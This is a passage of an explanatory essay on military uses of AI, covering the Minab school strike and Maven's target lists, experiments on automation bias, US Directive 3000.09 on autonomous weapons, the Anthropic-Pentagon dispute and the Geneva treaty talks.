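Armed forces also use AI to draw up target lists for planned attacks. Planners choose these targets, often buildings, hours or days ahead. Unlike operators of automatic defences, they do not have to act before an incoming missile arrives, but they can still act on stale data.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, reports that two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian counts are higher.

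The school stood on land that had belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. By 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows play markings on the ground. One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late. The building's coordinates were accurate, but its label was about nine years out of date.

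A tracking filter drops an aircraft after a short time without an echo. A target database similarly needs to limit how long an identification stays valid without a new check, and the Pentagon may have had a weak version of such a limit. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays CNN's account, based on three sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency". Yet officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had expected Maven to flag stale information. Perhaps the warnings appeared in a different program, or the staff who saw them were not the ones relying on Maven.

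### What officials have established about Minab

The Pentagon has published no finding that traces the strike to outdated data. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold their report on the strike at least until after the elections. It was still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The evidence for outdated data is nevertheless strong, because several news organisations obtained similar accounts from officials and the satellite images are public.

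In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had failed to update its intelligence and confirm that the building was a military target, as The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports. The mission called this reckless and a war crime. It also said that the Americans had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This differs from the accounts of an old database label, though planners could have believed both the intelligence and the label. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

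The role of AI is less certain. Planners used Palantir's Maven software to prepare the attack. It combines more than 150 kinds of data, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that it cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. The school was already labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, which then listed it among the recommended targets for the first day, so the false label predated any use of AI on the list. None of the main accounts claims that a recognition model mistook a picture of the school for a base.

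Reports also differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. Military Times writes that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications, while The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The newspaper's sources said that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked about AI's role in March.

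The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times described several contributing failures: outdated intelligence, rushed planning, cuts in civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people rather than AI, but said reviewers had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. The evidence so far suggests that over-reliance on AI may have contributed, but no official finding has established that it did.

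The length of the target list probably made the error harder to catch. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 99% of the entries on a list of 1,000 are correct, ten are wrong. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that planners had only days to assess and approve the list. Even so, if ten teams had worked around the clock for three days, they could have spent about 43 minutes on each target, far longer than a ship's crew has to respond to a sea-skimming missile. Planners could also have postponed striking a doubtful building at little risk.

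Several checks might have caught the error. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Military doctrine also provides for an optional review of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested one, according to The Decoder. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require.

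### Opposing automatic systems

Two automatic systems could start a fight that neither government wanted. One side's machine might respond to a false contact, the other side's machine might respond to that, and the exchange could grow before anyone can stop it. Let m be the average number of new automatic responses that each response provokes. If m is below 1, the exchange tends to die out after about 1/(1 − m) responses, or two if m is 0.5. If m is above 1, it tends to grow. For example, if m is 1.5, each round takes five seconds and commanders need a minute to intervene, there will have been almost 390 responses on average by then.

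*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, published in 2020 by the American research institute RAND, describes a war game in which both sides had highly automated forces. Players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had, and the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. This is early and weak evidence, since it comes from a single game in which people had to imagine how the machines would behave. There seems to be no confirmed case of opposing automatic weapons escalating a real conflict by themselves.

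Purely defensive weapons should keep m low. Shooting down a missile gives the enemy's machines little to respond to, but firing at a launcher, a radar or a crewed aircraft can provoke a response. In 2003, an American F-16 attacked an American Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked onto it, though a pilot made that decision. Financial markets are a closer analogy for speed. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive down share prices within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's computer paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Two armed forces at war have no shared exchange that could impose such a pause.

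Supporters of automation reply that faster and better sensing can prevent the first mistake. If a sensor recognises an aircraft approaching at 250 metres per second from 10 km farther out, the crew gains 40 seconds to check it. Software can also look for reasons to disqualify a target, and after Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for them. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies, but there are no published figures on how many errors it finds or misses. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

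Whether faster sensing makes mistakes less likely depends largely on whether commanders use the time it saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the Iran campaign used these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, which left operators very little time to review each one.

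## Experiments on whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Extra time to review a target helps only if the reviewer uses it to find errors. Researchers have tested this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. The results differ widely. In one set of experiments, participants reversed most of their judgements when a robot disagreed with them at random. In another, soldiers were warier of a machine's advice than of a human's.

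### Aircraft silhouettes and a random robot

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 10 or 7 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

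Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those who knew a little, and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence. In their view, people with a little knowledge trust AI too much, and people with more know its limits.

However, some of the people who switched were accepting good advice, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants also had reason to want help, since they got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance.

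Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured the harm from bad advice more directly. Their participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that a mistake could mean killing children.

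In the first experiment, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their identifications in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 54%. In the second, 423 people online reversed theirs 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. A humanlike robot had only slightly more influence than a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

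The participants had little chance of discovering that the robot was useless, because nobody told them which answers were right. In the first experiment, a robot that was right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, would have disagreed with a typical participant in about four of the 12 trials. The actual robot, which answered at random, disagreed in about six, a difference few people would notice. The participants wrongly assumed from the start that the robot was good at the task. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although it had warned them that it could be wrong.

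### Cadets and soldiers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment from May 2025 in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the aircraft task. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When an AI gave wrong advice that participants could have checked against the image, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the survey group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice score. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made hardly any difference to the survey group.

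This result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers from a selective academy and scored 77% during practice, compared with 52% for the public. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also measured the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is right. They report it in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's. These figures are probably much too high. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice, so the count seems to treat cadets as averse even when they kept a correct first answer that the AI had agreed with.

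In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that AI had no detectable effect, good or bad, on decisions to shoot. Each of 81 officer cadets watched 12 video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to fire a simulated gun. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

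The cadets could see for themselves whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera. In the project's full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues therefore limit the finding to fairly simple situations where people feel confident about what they see. The experiment was also small. If a third of the 972 decisions fell into each label condition and cadets were right about 80% of the time, it could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more.

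The largest military sample comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he co-authored. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. More detailed information removed the difference, and the researchers found no automation bias.

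The comparison shows which source the soldiers preferred, but not whether they caught errors. Suppose they approved 80% of mistaken strikes proposed by officers and 70% of those proposed by an AI. They would prefer the officers but still approve most of the AI's mistaken strikes. More information made them more willing to approve the AI's strikes, which is an improvement only if those strikes were sound. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

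### Why reviewers miss errors

People learn to trust a system that is usually right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that participants made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators who check repeatedly and find no mistakes begin to check less carefully. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their software in a similar way.

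A more accurate machine can be safer overall even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches half the errors, 5% of its outputs are uncaught mistakes. If it is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches only a fifth, 0.8% are. But the reviewer contributes much less in the second case, so a commander who counts on the reviewer to catch half the errors will overestimate the protection that review provides.

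Time pressure also makes people more likely to accept advice, although its effect is hard to isolate. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time limits with more heavily obscured images. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives a plausible example in which a pilot choosing quickly from a drone's list of targets might not notice that the software has wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft as a threat.

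Reviewers also need something to compare the machine's answer with. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image, and those who reversed their answers had been less confident in them. The Australian cadets had the scene in front of them and largely ignored the labels. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results, though the participants and tasks also differed.

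A machine can also limit which options a reviewer is able to compare. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow the options long before a commander realises there was a choice. If software has removed alternatives from a list, even a careful reviewer will consider only the options that remain.

Independent evidence helps only if people look at it and believe it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students flew a simulated aircraft with advice from a usually reliable computer. When the computer recommended a wrong action, about 65% of the students followed the recommendation, although accurate gauges on the same screen contradicted it.

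Over months or years, reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the machine. The best recent evidence comes from a 2025 report by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues on doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost skill may have contributed to the drop. Operators of air defences may be more vulnerable, because they rarely face real attacks and so get little practice.

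### What a reviewer adds

A reviewer can stop a mistaken shot but can also block a necessary one. Let w be the share of wrong engagements that the reviewer stops and g the share of right ones that the reviewer blocks. If a system proposes W wrong engagements and A right ones, then

wrong shots = W × (1 − w)

attacks left unanswered = A × g

A right engagement that the reviewer approves too late also counts towards g.

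If a friendly jet's IFF reply fails to appear, a wrong track can look exactly like a right one on the display. A reviewer who sees only that display will, on average, block the same share of wrong engagements as right ones, so w equals g, and being more suspicious raises both.

A separate sensor, such as a camera trained on the aircraft, lets the reviewer stop many more wrong shots without blocking more right ones. The following figures are invented and assume that a system proposes 1,000 engagements, of which 900 are against real attacks:

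| Reviewer | Wrong engagements stopped (w) | Right engagements blocked (g) | Wrong shots | Attacks left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Sees only the machine's display | 10% | 10% | 90 | 90 |
| Has a separate sensor | 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 |
| Has a separate sensor but acts on it half the time | 40% | 5% | 60 | 45 |

The last row represents a reviewer with automation bias, who often accepts the machine's answer even when the sensor contradicts it. This bias halves the number of wrong shots the reviewer prevents, but it also halves the number of attacks left unanswered.

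The second row is the worst case for a reviewer without a separate sensor. A careful reviewer can catch some errors, such as the supposed dive reported on the Vincennes, by checking the machine's own display. A separate sensor can also fail for the same reason as the first, which moves w back towards g.

Whether review saves lives overall depends on how many of the proposed engagements are right. It does so when

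w × W × L_wrong > g × A × L_miss

where L_wrong and L_miss are again the losses from a wrong shot and a missed attack. With four people in each harmless aircraft and 200 lives at risk in each attack, the reviewer with a separate sensor saves 320 lives by preventing 80 wrong shots. But 90 attacks go unanswered, which could cost 18,000 lives if each one kills everyone at risk and no other defence stops it. If only ten of the 1,000 engagements are against real attacks, the same reviewer prevents 792 wrong shots and saves 3,168 people, while one unanswered attack costs 200.

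Requiring approval for every shot could therefore be harmful during a mass missile attack but worthwhile on a quiet night. But the crew has to know which situation it is in, and the same false information can mislead it about that too.

### Training, warnings, delays and evidence

Training is the most obvious remedy, and the West Point results are consistent with it working, but general education about AI may not be enough. In a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI, diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers inserted errors into half of the advice given to one group, which scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group that received unaltered advice. The training did not remove the harm, though it may have reduced it, which the trial could not show because it had no untrained group. The doctors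 were also free to ignore the advice and had far longer than a ship's crew to consider it.

Another remedy is to show people how uncertain the machine is. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with 30 flight instructors in a simulator, using an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw a continuously updated estimate of the aid's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people answering medical questions agreed less with a language model, and were right more often, when its answers began with expressions of doubt such as "I'm not sure, but".

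Showing operators how uncertain a system is helps only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate. The US Air Force's experimental missile-recognition model gave inflated confidence scores, and an operator who saw those scores would have found its errors more convincing.

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest this for lethal decisions but did not test it. They cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which people chose ingredients for healthier meals with help from an AI. Some participants had to wait for the advice, some had to decide for themselves first, and some saw the advice only if they asked for it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did, although participants tended to dislike the versions that worked best.

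A forced delay of ten seconds would use up half the time available to launch against the faster sea-skimming missile described earlier, though a crew would have ample time for it against a high, slow aircraft. A system could require the delay only when the estimated time to impact is long enough, but it would then skip the check for any aircraft it mistook for a fast missile.

Showing operators the evidence before the machine's recommendation is not enough on its own to ensure that they catch its mistakes. Holbrook's participants saw the images and gave an answer before the robot spoke, yet most changed their minds when it disagreed. The West Point cadets also answered first and rarely followed bad advice, but they could check it against visible features. Showing the evidence first may therefore work best if the evidence stays on the screen and the operator is skilled enough to interpret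 it.

A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs prompt users to verify an answer independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For an air-defence crew, a prompt to check whether a track is climbing might be more useful than a paragraph on why the computer classified it as hostile.

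### From the laboratory to a crew under attack

The aircraft task had realistic time limits, but its participants were in no danger. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task did not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful. Fear and fatigue could make a crew rely more on the machine, though a crew that had recently seen it fail might distrust it instead.

The experiments also included far more errors than a working system would produce. About half the advice in the aircraft studies was wrong. An operator who sees one false track in a year of correct ones has more reason to trust the machine and less practice at noticing a mistake. In this respect, the cadets' 8% is probably too optimistic for a real crew.

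The researchers chose the advice at random, so it was as likely to contradict the participants' expectations as to confirm them. In real incidents, the false information often agreed with what people already expected, as it did for the lookouts off Kiska and the crew of the Gettysburg. A reviewer would then have reason to accept the error both because the machine reported it and because it matched their expectations, and these experiments mainly measure the effect of the machine's advice.

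Crews work in teams, where a colleague with better information can correct a mistake, but several people can also repeat the same false report, as they did on the Vincennes. Most of these experiments tested people one at a time, so they provide little evidence about whether a junior operator would challenge a captain who had already decided to fire.

Finally, in the aircraft and robot experiments, nothing happened until the participant answered, whereas a person supervising a weapon in automatic mode permits the shot by doing nothing. Skitka's experiment came closer to this situation, because some events required action even though the computer gave no alert. Participants who relied on the computer missed about 41% of these events, while those who watched the gauges without a computer missed about 3%.

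## The American directive on human judgement in autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets the conditions under which a crew may switch a weapon to automatic and then only watch it. People in a similar role in Skitka's experiment missed about two events in five. The directive binds the whole department, from weapon designers to commanders in the field. It is internal policy, not law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

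Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the directive in 2012 as the first American policy on autonomy in weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A May 2017 change to the original, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2012), only updated titles and references. The present version took effect on 25 January 2023. Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the original, called it the first major update. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and co-wrote the aircraft-silhouette study, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense.

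Horowitz was right, at least about the definition. FAS, an organisation of American scientists, quoted the 2012 definition, which covered weapons that act without further intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 definition has only "an operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person. The official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), attributed the update to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment.

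On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, as the research institute CSIS explains in *Defining Autonomy*. No new text seems to have appeared by the end of November, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. The Pentagon could have changed it without telling the public, though. It revised its doctrine on choosing targets that way in April, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

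### What "appropriate levels" requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the weapons it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement.

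Under the directive, reviewers look for human judgement in the planning and use of the weapon as a whole. A commander can exercise this judgement by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on, and against what targets. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapon systems, a procedure that would be pointless if judgement meant approving every shot, because no such weapon could pass.

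A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class, such as every aircraft of a certain model. A Phalanx in automatic mode fires at anything that meets its criteria for course and speed, so it is an autonomous weapon system.

The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg both decided to fire, so a person exercised judgement each time. The directive's rules on displays and training bear on such mistakes, but its judgement standard concerns whether people can decide, which they can do even when their information is false.

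### Tests, senior approval and waivers

Every weapon the directive covers must undergo realistic testing against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or get more input from an operator. After the first operational tests, engineers must check that any change to the software has not weakened critical safety features. If Skeel was right about the Patriot's clock, this kind of check might have caught the incomplete update before Dhahran.

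The directive's list of possible causes of failure includes coding errors, poor communications, jamming, decoys and human error. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The directive gives no number for an acceptable level. Suppose the navy wanted to be 95% sure that a gun would wrongly engage fewer than a share p of the friendly aircraft that approach it. If every test succeeds, the number of independent tests needed is about

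n = 3 / p

For 1 aircraft in 10,000, that means 30,000 approaches without a mistake. No navy could fly that many, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation, which the directive encourages. Programmers can only simulate errors they have thought of, and probably few would have thought of a tow cable 3,000 feet too short.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces put them into use:

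| | Before development | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
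| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Preventing mistakes | The design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target | Someone monitors changes in the surroundings, the data inputs and the way crews use it |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing rules or the standard of human judgement. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces a legislative provision that would require the secretary of defence to give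 notice of waivers.

Outsiders can hardly tell how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that no weapon was known to have gone through it as of 2019. In October 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the updated process, or when. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could use a list of reviewed weapons to prepare for them, but the Pentagon could publish the number of approvals and refusals without naming the weapons.

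### The exception for defending ships and bases

Many automatic defensive systems do not need the senior review. To be exempt, a weapon must meet four conditions. An operator must be able to supervise it, which means being able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Its targets must be materiel (equipment, not people), although a crewed aircraft presumably still counts as equipment. It must serve local defence. The attacks it is meant to stop must either leave very little time to respond or be numerous enough that they could overwhelm the defenders.

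The weapon may protect a crewed ship or vehicle, or a base with people in it. It can also be some distance from the base and fire as part of a network. A similar exception covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Before development and again before use, officials must document that a weapon qualifies, and commanders may not use or modify it for other purposes without specific approval.

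These conditions describe the weapon's intended use. Jarrett's Phalanx was there to stop missiles, so it would have met the conditions in 1991 even though it fired at chaff. The exception removes only the senior review, and testing, training and a legal review are still compulsory.

The Pentagon has recently been shortening some of those remaining checks for weapons that shoot down drones. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted legal reviews of such weapons finished within ten days of the necessary information arriving (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. In a corrected version from November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected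 copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Hegseth has a point, because slow paperwork can leave a base without a working defence for months, which also puts it at risk. But an automatic anti-drone gun that protects a base would normally fall under the exception, so these shorter reviews would be the main ones it gets. Officials must also reuse earlier approvals and test results for commanders who face the same threat. Two bases can face the same drones even though only one is beside a busy airport, where far more of the objects overhead are harmless. A careful reviewer could treat the airport as a material change, but would have little time to notice it.

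### A ship's gun in automatic mode

An American destroyer with its Phalanx set to automatic easily meets the conditions of the exception, because the ship has a crew, the targets are missiles and time is short. The navy still has to show that the gun works against decoys and that its fire stays within the intended area. The second requirement matters for neighbouring ships, since the rounds that killed an officer aboard the Iwo Jima came from a gun that had already hit its target.

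Under the directive, the supervising operator needs a control that can stop the gun, clear instructions for using it and a display that shows the system's status. The directive does not specify the operator's rank, how many weapons one person may watch or how much time that person must have. By the figures given earlier, the Phalanx opens fire about 19 seconds after its tracking radar locks on to a missile flying at 300 metres per second, and about six seconds after lock-on if the missile is flying at 900. If the operator takes two seconds to react after the first round, a modern gun will have fired 150 rounds before it stops.

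The directive defines supervision by the weapon's design, so a gun with a working stop control counts as supervised even if its operator has left the room, as Stark's had. Leaving the operator's seat empty could still breach the commander's duty to take appropriate care. The directive leaves that judgement to the chain of command.

The directive requires designers to use data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. Applied strictly, this rule and the one on status feedback might have given Gettysburg's crew a clear warning of failed IFF replies. But the directive sets no maximum age for a track and does not require a second, independent source before the weapon fires. The only explicit duty to monitor changes in "data inputs" is part of the senior review, which is not required for the gun. Other paragraphs require monitoring for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings,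 and a willing programme office could stretch these to cover a failing data link.

The exception covers both the Phalanx and a launcher several kilometres from the base it protects. The gap matters more for the launcher, because it may depend on tracks from somewhere else, while the Phalanx has its own radars.

### The arguments over the standard

Supporters value the directive's flexibility. Horowitz stressed that it sets requirements for weapons to meet and prohibits no particular weapon. American diplomats have similarly argued in Geneva that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon. A rule requiring human approval for each shot would rule out the Phalanx's automatic mode.

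Speed is the Pentagon's other main reason. In its revised targeting doctrine, quoted by NDTV, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that fast wars may require completely autonomous ones. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in June that its new AI tools would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision, and another official said that commanders remain in charge. Holding the commander responsible is sensible, and it gives a captain good reason to ask about faulty equipment before a battle. It helps much less in the last ten seconds, when the captain can only use what is on the display.

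Human Rights Watch called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* went further, arguing that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. The critics have a strong case because the directive doesn't define "appropriate", so two officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon and both claim to follow the text. Bode and Watts's objection also applies, because a weapon meets the directive's definition of supervision if an operator has the power to intervene, even though the operator may not have time to use it.

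Just Security recommends keeping the directive but tightening its definitions, partly because some weapons count as semi-autonomous only through doctrine and policy. CSIS wants a wider definition that includes the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. The current directive covers only weapon systems, so a program like Maven, which listed the school at Minab as a target, is probably outside it.

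In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) defended the 2023 procedures as rigorous and warned that revising them quickly could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it cut testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. Gallego and Human Rights Watch disagree about how good the directive is, but both of their views imply that weakening it would make it worse.

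### Anthropic and the question of who sets the rule

A Pentagon order in January 2026 required companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States.

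Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with defence contractors.

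Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the measures challenged in her court, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. Both rulings were provisional, and neither decided how much human judgement a weapon needs.

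The two sides' public statements about the weapons themselves were fairly close, but they disagreed about who could make the limit binding. No American statute appears to ban fully autonomous weapons in general, so "any lawful use" leaves the limit to policies that the Pentagon can change or waive. A contractual limit would be harder for the Pentagon to drop, but it would also give an unelected private company, which may know little about a particular operation, some power over what commanders can do in a war.

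NSPM-11 firmly favoured the government. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

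Congress could take the decision away from both by putting a standard into law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The House passed its version of the bill in July, but Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest over the war with Iran, according to *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (War on the Rocks). Negotiators were still working on a final text in November (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*).

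## The treaty talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons

Any standard Congress writes into law will bind only American forces. Since 2014 governments have discussed an international limit on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. The convention's bans and restrictions are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. A state can join the convention after accepting only two of these protocols, so one on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that chose to accept it.

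The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a given sentence, the chance that all 128 would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. The real odds differ because governments bargain and follow their allies, but the rule pushes drafters to delete whatever a single determined government dislikes.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks from informal meetings in 2014 to a standing Group of Governmental Experts, which the parties decided to set up in 2016. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). The instrument could be a binding treaty or a political declaration. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch,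 who kept revising a draft called the rolling text. The group adopted the elements on 4 September 2026.

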